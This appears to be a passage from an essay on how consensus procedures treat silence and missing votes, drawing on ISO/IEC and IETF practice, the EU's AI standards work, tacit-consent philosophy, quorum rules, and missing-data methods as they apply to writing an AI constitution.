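ISO and IEC also use a silence procedure for questions they expect to be uncontroversial. The committee circulates the question for four weeks and approves it if no P-member objects. An objection only moves the question to an ordinary vote, whereas under the UN's 2020 procedure a single objection defeated the draft.

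### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, tries to avoid voting. It has participants but no formal members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus". Resnick wrote *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) to explain what he thought this should mean, because he saw groups slipping into majority rule.

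Resnick advises a chair to ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. The group then examines each reason. The group may change the design, or the objector may come to accept it. Sometimes everyone agrees that the flaw is real but most think it is not worth fixing. In Resnick's example, an objector prefers protocol Y because it is simpler and more elegant than protocol X. The others agree that it is, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested design is too risky. They have addressed the objection without accommodating it, and the chair can declare rough consensus.

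At meetings, a chair sometimes asks each side to hum. This gives a sense of the room without producing a number that people might mistake for a result. It can also show how strongly people feel, since a few loud hums for A and many half-hearted ones for B may mean that some people see serious problems with B. But some people hum louder than others, and some hum along with the crowd, so Resnick would use a hum only to decide where to start the discussion.

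Resnick's treatment of silence is almost the opposite of the WTO's. If tired objectors say "forget it, do what you want", they have given up, and the group still has to deal with the problem they raised. It also has to deal with a substantive issue if the person who raised it disappears. If nobody objects to a proposal but nobody supports it either, he thinks it absurd to claim that the group has agreed.

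Two cases show how far he takes this. In the first, a hundred people declare a protocol ready, but there is no consensus because nobody has answered a few people's warning that it will congest the network. In the second, about five experts have explained why they prefer a well-tested algorithm to a colleague's more elegant one. The colleague recruits a hundred people, many from the company's sales and marketing staff, to write in support of the elegant one. The chair asks them whether they have any new information and gets no reply. The chair can then find rough consensus for the well-tested algorithm, since the group has already answered the only argument the hundred put forward.

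*Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that Resnick was presenting fundamental changes as a clarification of existing practice. Under the IETF's older guidelines, the dominant view should generally prevail, and 51% is not enough for rough consensus while 99% is more than enough. Resnick's final text acknowledges the disagreement, and the IETF published it as an informational document without changing its rules. In a later mailing-list discussion of an online humming tool, Resnick wrote that many chairs and participants consider the document a good guide, though he acknowledged that some groups might not work that way.

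### Who decides that an objection has been answered

In ISO and IEC, the committee's leadership is solely responsible for judging whether an answer to an objection is good enough. The chair must set aside any national position and has no vote. If two or more P-members disagree with the chair's decision after an enquiry, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.

A national body can also appeal within eight weeks. An appeal against a subcommittee's decision goes first to its parent committee, then to the management board and finally to the organisation's council. The national body can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that the decision harms trade or a public interest such as safety, health or the environment. Appeals about drafts must also involve a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the standard continues during an appeal, up to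 and including the final vote. Only national bodies can appeal, so a consumer group or a dissenting expert must first persuade one to take up the case.

An IETF chair has similar discretion but owes the objector an explanation. Reporting that many people thought the objection invalid is not enough, because that would amount to a vote. An objector can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground. The people hearing the appeal can check the chair's reasons against the record of the discussion, which they could not do if the chair had reported only an impression of the group's opinion.

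Flater (2024), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is less comfortable with this reliance on judgement. In *Measuring social consensus*, he sees voting as a way to measure agreement. When cooperation breaks down, the losing side may dispute the chair's opinion, but a count at least gives them evidence of how little support they have. ISO and IEC already combine judgement and counting to some extent, by taking comments and then holding a ballot.

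### AI standards committees

The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, works under these rules. Until this year ISO, IEC and the joint committee on information technology to which SC 42 belongs each had a supplement to the *Directives*. ISO (2026) announced in May that a single edition would replace them. JSA, the Japanese standards association, explains that another change this year means only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds when several committees run a project together. The choice of lead committee could therefore decide the result for a standard on AI in health care, for example.

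SC 42 already deals with questions of value. Its projects include guidance on ethical and societal concerns and a standard on how organisations use AI to nudge people's behaviour, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

JTC 21, a committee of CEN and CENELEC (the European counterparts of ISO and IEC), writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard can be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission had expected the standards by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that the work would extend into 2026, partly to secure consensus among those involved. Answering objections takes time, and at the end of 2025 one working group was still working through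 more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft on risk management.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go back to the working groups for final comments. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the last formal vote if the enquiry went well. JTC 21 would then publish the standard and address the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

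The second measure abandons the principle that makes this approach attractive. A national body could point out a real flaw, and the committee could publish the standard without answering because enough other countries had voted yes. On Resnick's account, that would not be consensus. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people in the work opposed the package. JTC 21's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took account of experts' concerns. The committee saw a new calendar at its November meeting, still subject to change, with strict time limits for resolving comments.

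The first of the standards, on quality management, may not have needed the shortcut. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025. Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies then had 12 weeks to vote and comment, while partner organisations could only comment. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 11 June 2026 as the close of a formal approval vote on the standard, which suggests that the committee did not skip that stage. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard applied from 14 October 2026. The risk management draft reached its enquiry only in May 2026.

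### Can anyone answer a moral objection?

When someone warns that a protocol will congest the network, engineers can add a mechanism that slows traffic down, simulate a busy network and show the objector the result. Suppose instead that a developer wants its model to discuss abortion without taking sides, and someone objects that being neutral about a grave injustice is wrong. The developer can reply that the model talks to people of every persuasion and should not steer them. This is a serious reason, but the objector has probably already heard and rejected it, and no simulation will show who is right. If a chair then declares the objection answered, this means only that the chair, or most of the group, found the reply convincing.

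The problem is worst in Resnick's case of five against a hundred. The chair can disregard the sales staff because they know nothing about whether the algorithm works, and their number has no effect on whether it does. But people who cannot defend their moral views in a debate still have to live with the AI system, so their number matters.

The ISO/IEC ballot also makes it hard to object to a standard as a whole. A national body might believe that no organisation should use AI to nudge people, and that a standard would make the practice respectable. No edit to a clause would meet this objection. If the body votes no on these grounds, officials will ask whether its comments are technical, and if they cannot agree, the matter goes to the management board. If the body submits no technical comments, its no vote does not count.

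One reply is that many objections to a principle are partly factual. Someone might object that a model trained to recommend seeing a doctor will be useless to people who cannot afford to see one. The developer can test this by training a model on the principle and asking it the questions such people would ask. If the answers are useless, the objection was right and the developer can rewrite the principle.

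Standards committees have never dealt only with facts. The engineers who preferred protocol X were weighing the work new code would require against the benefits of a cleaner design, and people with different interests could reach a different judgment. The European Commission found a deeper disagreement when it examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's quality management requirements, in part because the standard and the Act use fundamentally different concepts of "risk". A committee can answer every comment on a draft without settling a question as basic as what "risk" means.

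Resnick does not promise to satisfy objectors. He asks the group to consider the objection honestly and explain why it is going ahead, and a developer can do both for a moral objection. People who read a careful reply to their argument and still lose at least learn why, which they would not learn from a percentage.

The duty to answer objections therefore carries over to values quite well, but a chair's power to close the matter because the answer seems good enough does not. For an AI constitution, answering every objection and then voting, as ISO/IEC does, is a better model than rough consensus, provided the vote includes people whose reasons are not technical.

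### People who cannot attend or argue

Committees can answer only the objections they hear. Flater cites a study by Andersson and colleagues of the Swedish committee that contributes to ISO's information security standards. Most of the committee's participants were silent and passive, and a small group of active members decided for themselves when resistance was too strong to override or came from someone too important to ignore.

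JTC 21 appears to have a broader mix of participants. ETUC reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argues that a few large companies dominate the work. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part make it hard for civil society groups to contribute.

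In one respect this method serves such groups better than a vote would. They need only one person in the room, and a point counts just as much if somebody else makes it for them. During a European enquiry, anyone with an interest can comment without joining a committee. The EU also pays for some groups to take part, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for all their standards work.

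But somebody still has to put the objection into words. A participant in Polis who presses "Pass / Unsure" gives the organisers no argument to answer, even if they passed because they disliked the statement. OpenAI's 2025 survey is more promising in this respect, because participants gave reasons for their rankings, which the company could have answered. Organisers can also ask people who stayed silent what worries them. Unless they do, this approach does nothing for silent dissenters, although it works well for confident objectors.

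### A chair who works for the developer

The chair's discretion is a bigger problem when a company runs the process. An ISO chair answers to national bodies, which can appeal the chair's decisions to a higher body. The person who decides whether objections to an AI constitution have been answered would probably work for the developer, whose staff also approve the final text. Flater warns that if someone can keep rejecting a group's decisions until it makes the one they want, the group only serves to pass off that person's will as consensus.

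A developer could reduce this danger by letting an outside body hear appeals and by publishing each objection next to its answer, so that readers can judge for themselves. JTC 21 offers little precedent for this. The public cannot see its meeting agendas or minutes, and the Commission argues that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, called for talks on whether the Commission has the legal means to require more openness. A developer that gives its constitution away has no such sales to protect, so it would need another reason to keep the objections and its answers private.

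## The view that only expressed support counts

On a stricter view than Resnick's, only people who say yes to a proposal count as supporting it, so anyone who wants to act in a group's name must ask for its approval. Philosophers have argued about this for more than three centuries, mostly about governments, because hardly anyone has ever said yes to the government they live under.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

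Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the claim that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can make them subject to a government. Since few people ever state this consent, Locke argued that they can also give it tacitly. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads consents to obey its laws, which in effect covers everyone inside the borders.

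Locke thought tacit consent was weaker than express consent. The duty it creates ends when a person gives up their land and leaves, and only an express promise makes someone a member of the society.

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher Hume replied, in *Of the Original Contract*, that people can consent to a government by staying in its country only if they believe they have a choice. He argued that most people think they owe allegiance to a government because they were born under it. Many could not leave anyway, such as a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages. Hume compared this artisan to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since he would drown if he jumped off. Hume thought a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws comes closest to real tacit consent.

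Hume also described how silence can protect a ruler whom almost nobody wants. A usurper's own helpers may wish for his fall but do nothing because none of them knows what the others think, and on Locke's account they have all consented.

### Five tests for silence

The philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for tacit consent in a 1976 article. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he revised the argument and illustrated it with a company's board meeting. The chairman proposes moving next week's compulsory meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the board members have consented and must now come on Tuesday, provided that the situation meets five conditions. An organiser can use each condition as a test.

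| Condition | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Did each person know that the situation called for their consent? | A board member is asleep |
| A time and a means to object | Did each person have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it? | The chairman moves on without a pause |
| A clear deadline | Did each person know when it would be too late? | The chairman closes the matter without warning |
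| Ease | Could each person object by reasonable and fairly easy means? | Objectors must do a back handspring |
| No severe penalty | Could each person object without suffering serious harm? | The chairman, who is also the local magistrate, jails objectors |

The first three conditions rule out silence caused by misunderstanding, and the last two rule out silence caused by inability or fear. Ordinary awkwardness does not invalidate consent. A board member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes them nervous, or because objecting might lose them a lift to the station, has still consented. If a condition is not met, the organiser can ask the silent people afterwards whether they meant to consent, and Simmons accepts their confirmation.

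Some of the silences at the WTO would fail these tests. The United States said in December 2025 that it had not known there was a decision to object to. If that is true, its silence fails the test of awareness. A mission cannot easily object when its only available diplomat is in another meeting. A developer that posts a draft AI constitution online would also have trouble meeting the awareness test, since most of the people who use its model will never hear of the draft.

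Simmons argues that living in a country also fails to count as consent, because most people never face a clear choice between staying and leaving. Plato's Socrates says Athens offered its citizens this choice when they came of age, telling them they could take their property and go if they disliked its laws. Such an offer could meet the first three conditions, and a government could pay the fares of the poor. But people cannot take their home, family and friends with them, so leaving may still do them too much harm. Simmons concludes that very few citizens have consented to their government, either tacitly or expressly. They may have other reasons to obey it, just as someone who joins a game of baseball may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to.

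Some philosophers reject such demanding conditions. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person can rebut. But people can rebut a presumption only if they know about it and have somewhere to object, which brings back most of Simmons's tests. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, gives up Locke's idea that people consent by residing somewhere and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. By that definition, the people living under Hume's usurper consented too, because they did not actively dissent.

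Under Simmons's five tests, silence can be enough, but it seldom is in a large group, where an organiser cannot find out what each person knew or feared. Even when silence passes all five, it is evidence of permission, not approval. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a set of notes on the 1976 article, gives the example of someone who consents because they are embarrassed to be the only dissenter. If no one objects, the chairman may move the meeting to Tuesday, but he needs a show of hands before he can report that the board prefers Tuesdays.

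### Three rules that require a stated yes

The simplest way to put this view into practice is to require an absolute majority, which is a majority of all members. Silence then works like a no, much as a pass lowers a statement's score in Polis. Flater distinguishes a voting body's nominal size from its size without vacant seats. In a body of 100 seats with ten vacancies, an absolute majority is 51 if vacant seats count and 46 if they don't.

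Quorums are usually less demanding than an absolute majority requirement. With a turnout quorum, a vote is valid only if a minimum number of people take part, and a majority of the votes cast then decides it. With an approval quorum, a minimum number must vote yes, and they must also outnumber those who vote no. An approval quorum of more than half the electorate is equivalent to an absolute majority requirement.

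A turnout quorum fits this view badly, although people often defend it as a guarantee of broad support. Votes against a proposal also count toward the quorum, so opponents who vote help make the result valid, which gives them a reason not to vote.

### The quorum paradox

Suppose 100 people can vote and the turnout quorum is 40. If 35 vote yes and 10 vote no, turnout is 45 and the proposal passes. The 10 opponents could defeat it by staying at home, because turnout would then be 35. Only six of them need to stay away, since that would bring turnout down to 39.

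If enough opponents stay away, they can defeat any proposal whose yes votes alone fall short of the quorum. A proposal with 40 or more yes votes is safe from a boycott because its supporters meet the quorum by themselves.

The Council of Europe (2022) gives a more extreme example in its guidelines on referendums. If 48% of voters favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% do not intend to vote, a quorum of half the electorate lets the 5% defeat the proposal by staying at home. They will probably not campaign either, so fewer people will hear about the vote and turnout will fall further. The guidelines also warn that officials may be tempted to falsify the turnout.

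Pauly (2013) lists other drawbacks in *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*. Voters have to guess the turnout before deciding what to do, and they may guess wrong. The organiser can no longer tell what an abstention means, because determined opponents abstain along with people who do not care.

A turnout quorum can therefore reduce turnout. In the extreme case, which *Turnout and quorum in referenda* calls the "quorum paradox", expected turnout would exceed the quorum only if there were no quorum. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* examined referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries then in the European Union, and found that a turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ in other ways that affect turnout, but *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums* found a similar effect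 in the laboratory. Everyone voted when the quorum was small, but when it was large, people who expected to be in the minority tended to abstain, and low turnout often made the result invalid.

### Italy, June 2025

Italian voters can repeal a law by referendum, but only if more than half the electorate takes part. On 8 and 9 June 2025 they voted on five questions. Four concerned labour law, and the fifth would have let adults from outside the EU apply for citizenship after five years of residence instead of ten, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* explains.

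Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's coalition opposed the proposals and openly supported abstention. Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but did not vote, RTÉ (2025) reported. Turnout was 30.6%, according to AP News' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and job protections fails because of low turnout* (2025), so all five proposals failed. Italy News' *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum* (2025) reports yes votes of between 87% and 89% on three of the labour questions.

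About 27% of the electorate therefore voted yes on those questions, and between 3% and 4% voted no. If another 20% had turned out and all voted no, turnout would have been just over half and the proposals would have passed by about 27% to 23%. The opponents would have needed to bring out about another 24% of the electorate to defeat the proposals by voting, but they could defeat them by staying at home without bringing out anyone.

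The figures do not show how many Italians followed the coalition's advice and how many would have stayed at home anyway. NPR (2025) reported that left-wing leaders had also used boycotts, and that eight of nine referendums reached the quorum between 1974 and 1995, but only four of 34 have since then. Given that record, opponents of a proposal have little reason to vote.

### How an approval quorum removes the reward for silence

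An approval quorum counts only yes votes, so opponents cannot make a vote valid by taking part in it. The table shows the result for the group of 100 under each rule.

| Rule | 35 vote yes, 10 vote no | 35 vote yes, the 10 opponents stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum | Passes | Passes |
| Turnout quorum of 40 | Passes | Fails |
| Approval quorum of 30 | Passes | Passes |
| Approval quorum of 40 | Fails | Fails |
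| Absolute majority (51) | Fails | Fails |

Only the turnout quorum allows opponents to change the result by staying home. Under an approval quorum, an extra no vote can help defeat the proposal and can never help it pass, while an extra yes vote can never hurt it. Everyone therefore does at least as well by voting honestly as by doing anything else.

Pauly proved that, under modest assumptions, no other kind of rule has this property. He assumed that the rule treats all voters alike, always produces a decision, adopts a change if everyone votes for it, and never adopts one that lacks a majority of the votes cast. He also assumed that if a proposal with a majority fails, it would still fail with fewer votes on either side. A rule with no quorum also satisfies these conditions, since it is equivalent to an approval quorum of one.

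Combining an absolute majority with a turnout quorum does not work. Suppose a proposal put to 100 voters needs 51 yes votes and a turnout of 70. It passes with 60 yes votes and 15 no votes, but it fails if the 15 opponents stay at home, even though 60 voters have still expressly supported it.

Pauly assumes that voting takes no effort. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, assume that it takes some, and find that opponents may still stay at home under an approval quorum. If the quorum is more than half the electorate, a no vote can never change the result, because supporters who meet the quorum already outnumber everyone else. With a lower quorum, opponents may stay at home because they expect the supporters to fall short of it. *Turnout and quorum in referenda* concludes that the two kinds of quorum are essentially equivalent, but the limited evidence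 that Vorobyev and colleagues review suggests that approval quorums reduce turnout less than participation quorums do, and perhaps not at all.

An approval quorum is therefore the better choice for an organiser who wants a quorum, because it gives opponents no strategic reason to abstain. Some may still not bother to vote, so the number of noes may understate the opposition.

### Entrenchment and the power of the indifferent

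Requiring stated approval favours the status quo. In the earlier example of 100 people voting on a principle for an AI constitution, 40 said yes, 15 said no and 45 gave neither answer. Requiring an absolute majority would block the principle, although its supporters outnumbered its opponents by more than two to one. The Council of Europe warns that an approval quorum can make change too difficult, and that people who win the vote but miss the quorum will feel cheated. It advises against both turnout and approval quorums, but accepts approval quorums for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as a move from a federal to a centralised state.

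Locke argued that a society that needed everyone's consent for each decision would collapse almost immediately, because illness and business will always keep some people away from an assembly and the rest will disagree. He proposed that everyone agree once, at the start, to accept what the majority decides.

A lower threshold reduces the problem. An approval quorum of 30 would have let the principle through, and the organiser could keep the higher bar for decisions that are hard to reverse. One reason to put the burden on the people who want the change is that they can send reminders, explain the proposal better or rewrite it, and they usually have more time and staff than the average member. Under a non-objection rule, members who would oppose the proposal have to find out about it and stop it.

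The rule also gives power to people who do not care. Suppose 30 of the 100 badly need a principle, perhaps because they have a disability that the model handles poorly, and the other 70 have no opinion. Requiring an absolute majority would defeat this intense minority even though no one voted against it. The same requirement can protect an intense minority that opposes a change. If 40 people want to remove a principle that 15 depend on, and the other 45 stay silent, the principle remains because 40 votes are not a majority of the 100.

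One remedy is to add the ballot option "I accept what the others decide" and leave those who choose it out of the total. If 25 of the 45 silent people had chosen it, 75 people would remain, and the 40 supporters would be an absolute majority. Only expressed consent would still count, because the 25 would have expressly consented to the procedure, as Locke's founders did.

Another challenge is that any fixed quorum is arbitrary. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) ask how many votes the organiser needs to be confident of what the whole electorate wants. The answer changes as voting goes on, because a lead that would be convincing after most people have voted may mean little early on. They tested their rule on past votes at Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on how to spend its funds. With a 2% error tolerance, the rule would have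 settled the median vote on day 11 of 28, 15 days sooner than the existing system, and changed the outcome in fewer than 2% of cases.

The model assumes that when people vote has nothing to do with how they vote. If that is true, 35 yes votes and 10 noes from a group of 100 make it almost certain that most of the group is in favour, even without 51 yes votes. The assumption is false during a boycott, and an organiser who relied on it then would mistake the opponents' absence for agreement.

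### Who chose the default?

The case for a high bar is strongest when the existing arrangement has some claim to support. The Italian laws that survived in June 2025 had at least been through an elected parliament, but an AI system's existing behaviour comes from its developer, whose staff wrote the principles and hired the raters. If a proposed principle fails for lack of approval, the model keeps doing what the developer trained it to do rather than becoming neutral on the subject.

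Suppose a model refuses to discuss doses of prescription drugs, and the developer asks 100 people whether it should start to. Forty say yes, 15 say no and the rest are silent. If a change needs an absolute majority, the refusal stays, even though only 15 people expressed support for it. If the developer had instead asked the same people whether the model should refuse, that proposal would have failed too. Neither policy can get a majority, so the model keeps the one the developer had already chosen.

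Hume made a similar point about the English revolution of 1688. He wrote that a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. He did not doubt that most of them accepted the result willingly, but they had no say in it.

The developer can reply that its default is not arbitrary, since its staff may have tested the refusal and found that the alternative led to overdoses. The developer should tell the voters about that finding. It is a good reason to think the policy is right and to keep it, but it is not evidence that the public consented to the policy.

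A consistent defender of expressed support would hold the default to the same standard. Pauly describes a symmetrical version of the approval quorum, in which either side needs a majority of the votes cast and a minimum number of votes to win. If neither side reaches the minimum, somebody else decides. Similarly, when turnout in a Dutch local referendum is too low, the city council votes on the matter. In the example, the model would start to discuss doses if the minimum were 30, but neither policy would win if it were 50.

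Someone would then have to choose, because a model has to respond when a user asks about a dose. If the developer chooses alone, its policy will probably stay in place and the symmetry will be only formal. The developer could let an outside body choose, or keep its policy for a fixed period and then hold another vote. At the least, it could publish the vote on its policy, 15 for and 40 against.

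## The view that silence is missing data, and the evidence on why people stay silent

On one view, silence is missing data, like a blank in a hospital record. If a survey researcher asks 100 people whether they agree with a principle and only 55 answer yes or no, the other 45 probably have views too. The researcher tries to estimate those views rather than asking whether the 45 have consented.

Reporting only the 55 answers also involves a guess about the other 45, but the assumption is explicit in an estimate, so others can challenge it.

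### Low turnout as the normal case

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, mostly assumes that everyone affected by a decision votes. Meir (2025) argues in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* that theorists should treat partial participation as the norm. Turnout is 52% to 62% in American presidential elections, 30% to 80% in Swiss referendums, and 1% to 14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money.

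In an example from Meir, 60% of a population prefer option A to option B, but B can win if A's supporters know less about the vote or find it harder to take part. Proofs that a voting rule is fair also cover only the people who voted, so a rule that guarantees each group its proportional share of the outcome does so only among voters.

He wants theorists to check how each rule performs when people are missing. In the worst case, everyone missing is on the same side. A still wins if no more than 8% of people abstain, because its lead is larger than that. In the best case, the voters are a random sample of the population, and B has almost no chance if half of a population of one million votes.

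Low turnout does not always change the result. Meir cites a study of Swiss referendums which concluded that higher turnout would probably not have changed the outcomes, though it would have made them more legitimate in the public's eyes. But an organiser cannot know whether low turnout changed the result without some idea of who is missing and why.

### Missing at random, and how it fails

Statisticians distinguish three situations, which Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, define. Answers are "missing completely at random" if everyone is equally likely to be silent. They are "missing at random", a confusing name, if silence depends only on things the researcher knows about people, such as their age. Among people of the same age, supporters and opponents are then equally likely to answer:

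P(answers | opinion, age) = P(answers | age)

Answers are "missing not at random" if silence depends on the unrecorded opinion itself, even among people who look the same to the researcher.

Suppose 60 of the 100 people are over 40 and the rest are younger. Of the older people, 45 answer, 36 yes and 9 no. Only 10 of the younger people answer, 4 yes and 6 no. The total is 40 yes votes and 15 noes, or 73% support, but older people are over-represented among those who answered.

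If the answers are missing at random given age, we can apply the level of support among those who answered in each age group to the whole group. Support is 80% among the older people who answered, so about 48 of all 60 older people are in favour. It is 40% among the younger people who answered, so about 16 of all 40 younger people are in favour. Estimated support is therefore 64%, and a principle that needed two-thirds now fails. This method, called reweighting, is the standard way for pollsters to correct a lopsided sample.

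The correction goes wrong if young opponents are quieter than young supporters, or the other way round.

| Younger people's behaviour | Supporters among the 40 younger people | Estimated support | True support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally likely to answer | 16 | 64% | 64% |
| Opponents quieter | 8 | 64% | 56% |
| Supporters quieter | 28 | 64% | 76% |

The researcher receives the same 55 answers in every row, so no analysis of those answers can show which row is true.

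### Asking some of the silent people

The best way to find out is to collect more answers. In 1946 the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following up a postal questionnaire by interviewing a random sample of the people who did not return it. In the example, 30 younger people were silent, including 12 supporters in the first row, 4 in the second and 24 in the third. If the researcher persuaded ten of the 30, picked at random, to answer, about four would be in favour in the first row, one in the second and eight in the third. Ten interviews would not settle a close vote, but they would usually show whether the estimate was badly wrong.

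An organiser can also use a random sample from the start. Meir calculates that three people drawn from his 60–40 population would choose the less popular option about 35% of the time. With 101 people, the risk falls to about 2%. People in a small sample also have more reason to take part, because each has more influence on the result. But if some of those selected refuse, the organiser has missing data again.

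Sampling can also help when a list of statements is too long for anyone to finish. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing a short set of statements so that as many people as possible approve of at least one. It asks random samples of voters about batches of statements, adds the statement approved by the most people who approve of none chosen so far, and repeats. The number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements and does not depend on the number of voters. Because the algorithm picks the voters at random, the votes it does not collect are no different on average from those it does.

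Polis, the website used for Anthropic's 2023 exercise, works differently. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 128 statements per conversation but only about 32 votes per participant. From 2018 to early 2025, and again since July 2026, the software has given priority to statements that earlier participants liked. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected, other things being equal. An analyst who has the earlier votes can allow for this, but it is harder to allow for people who left early because they disliked what they were reading.

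### Filling in answers from similar people

Reweighting corrects a total, whereas imputation fills in each person's missing answers. Polis, for example, has to fill these gaps before it can group participants. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that uses the existing votes to estimate an overall average, how readily each person agrees with statements, and how popular each statement is. The method also learns a position for every person and statement on a scale, which might turn out to run from left to right. It predicts a vote by adding the first three numbers to the product of the two positions, so a person on the left gets a higher prediction for a statement on the left.

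A language model can also guess a missing answer from a description of the person. Holtdirk and colleagues tested this on four American and German surveys. They deleted half of the answers to each question, used several methods to fill them in, and checked whether the completed data showed the same link between people's answers and their political ideology as the real data. In all, they filled in more than five million answers. The best language model did about as well as the standard statistical methods, but it took about 15 minutes and they took seconds.

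When answers were missing at random, the 95% confidence intervals from one standard method contained the true value about 95% of the time. When silence depended on the answer itself, they did so 88% of the time, and the best language model did no better. Any method fitted to the people who answered will reproduce whatever is unusual about them. A language model also uses outside knowledge, but nobody can check from the survey whether that knowledge fits the people who were silent.

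Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using language models to propose ways the silent might differ from those who answered, so that researchers can see how much the result would change. An organiser in the example would then report a range, which is less convenient than a single figure but more honest: support is 64% if silence is unrelated to opinion, and 56% if young opponents are quieter.

### Letting someone else vote

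A person who does not want to vote can also give their vote to somebody they trust, so no one has to guess their opinion. Under "liquid democracy", the delegate can pass the vote on to a third person. Meir accepts that delegation can produce better results than full participation, especially when people abstain because they are unsure and can find a better-informed delegate.

In practice, people may delegate too much. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes two experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted. The groups made worse decisions than they would have if everyone had voted. Meir notes that the problem was how many people delegated, not that a few delegates had too much power.

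He proposes making a delegate's weight the square root of their number of followers. A delegate with 25 followers would have a weight of 5. If 24 followers were split evenly between two delegates, the delegates would have a combined weight of almost 7. Followers who wanted more influence would therefore have a reason to look for a less popular delegate, and might learn something about the issue while looking.

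### AI votes for people who are absent

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) tested whether language models could stand in for absent voters. It used a 2023 participatory budgeting vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, in which 1,703 residents divided points among 33 projects competing for 50,000 francs.

They first measured how much abstention matters without any AI votes. "Greedy" selection funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. The method of equal shares, which Aarau actually used, gives every voter an equal part of the budget, and that money can go only to projects the voter supported. The researchers removed voters at random, 40 times for each level of abstention, and counted how many projects joined or left the list of winners. Majumdar and colleagues report these averages in their supplement:

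| Voters removed | Changes under equal shares | Changes under greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 25% | 1.38 | 2.36 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.59 |
| 75% | 2.27 | 4.52 |
| 85% | 2.45 | 4.82 |

The published article adds that equal shares kept 84% of the original winners when 80% of voters were missing. The exact averages are less certain because the supplement's text gives 3.31 changes under greedy selection when more than half of voters abstain, lower than any figure in the table for that range.

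Majumdar and colleagues warn against directly comparing the stability of the two methods. Equal shares looks much more stable partly because it funds many more projects, and the cheap ones need so little support that they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects, the advantage of equal shares was much smaller.

Removing voters at random is also the best case for Meir. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) modelled the Aarau vote with half the respondents abstaining. The abstainers' mean age was 43, compared with 52 to 54 for the other respondents. In the model, a free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding, and two other projects gained it. The abstainers had supplied 64% of the points for the projects that lost funding, but only 26% for those that gained it.

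Majumdar and colleagues then gave language models a profile of each voter, including age, politics and the kinds of project they cared about, and asked for a ballot. On average, the models reproduced less than 6% of voters' preferences between pairs of projects in the real vote, compared with 84.5% in two-candidate American presidential elections. Predictions of the winners were more accurate than predictions of individual ballots, because some errors cancelled out. AI votes cast on behalf of people with low political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills also moved the result closer to that of the full vote.

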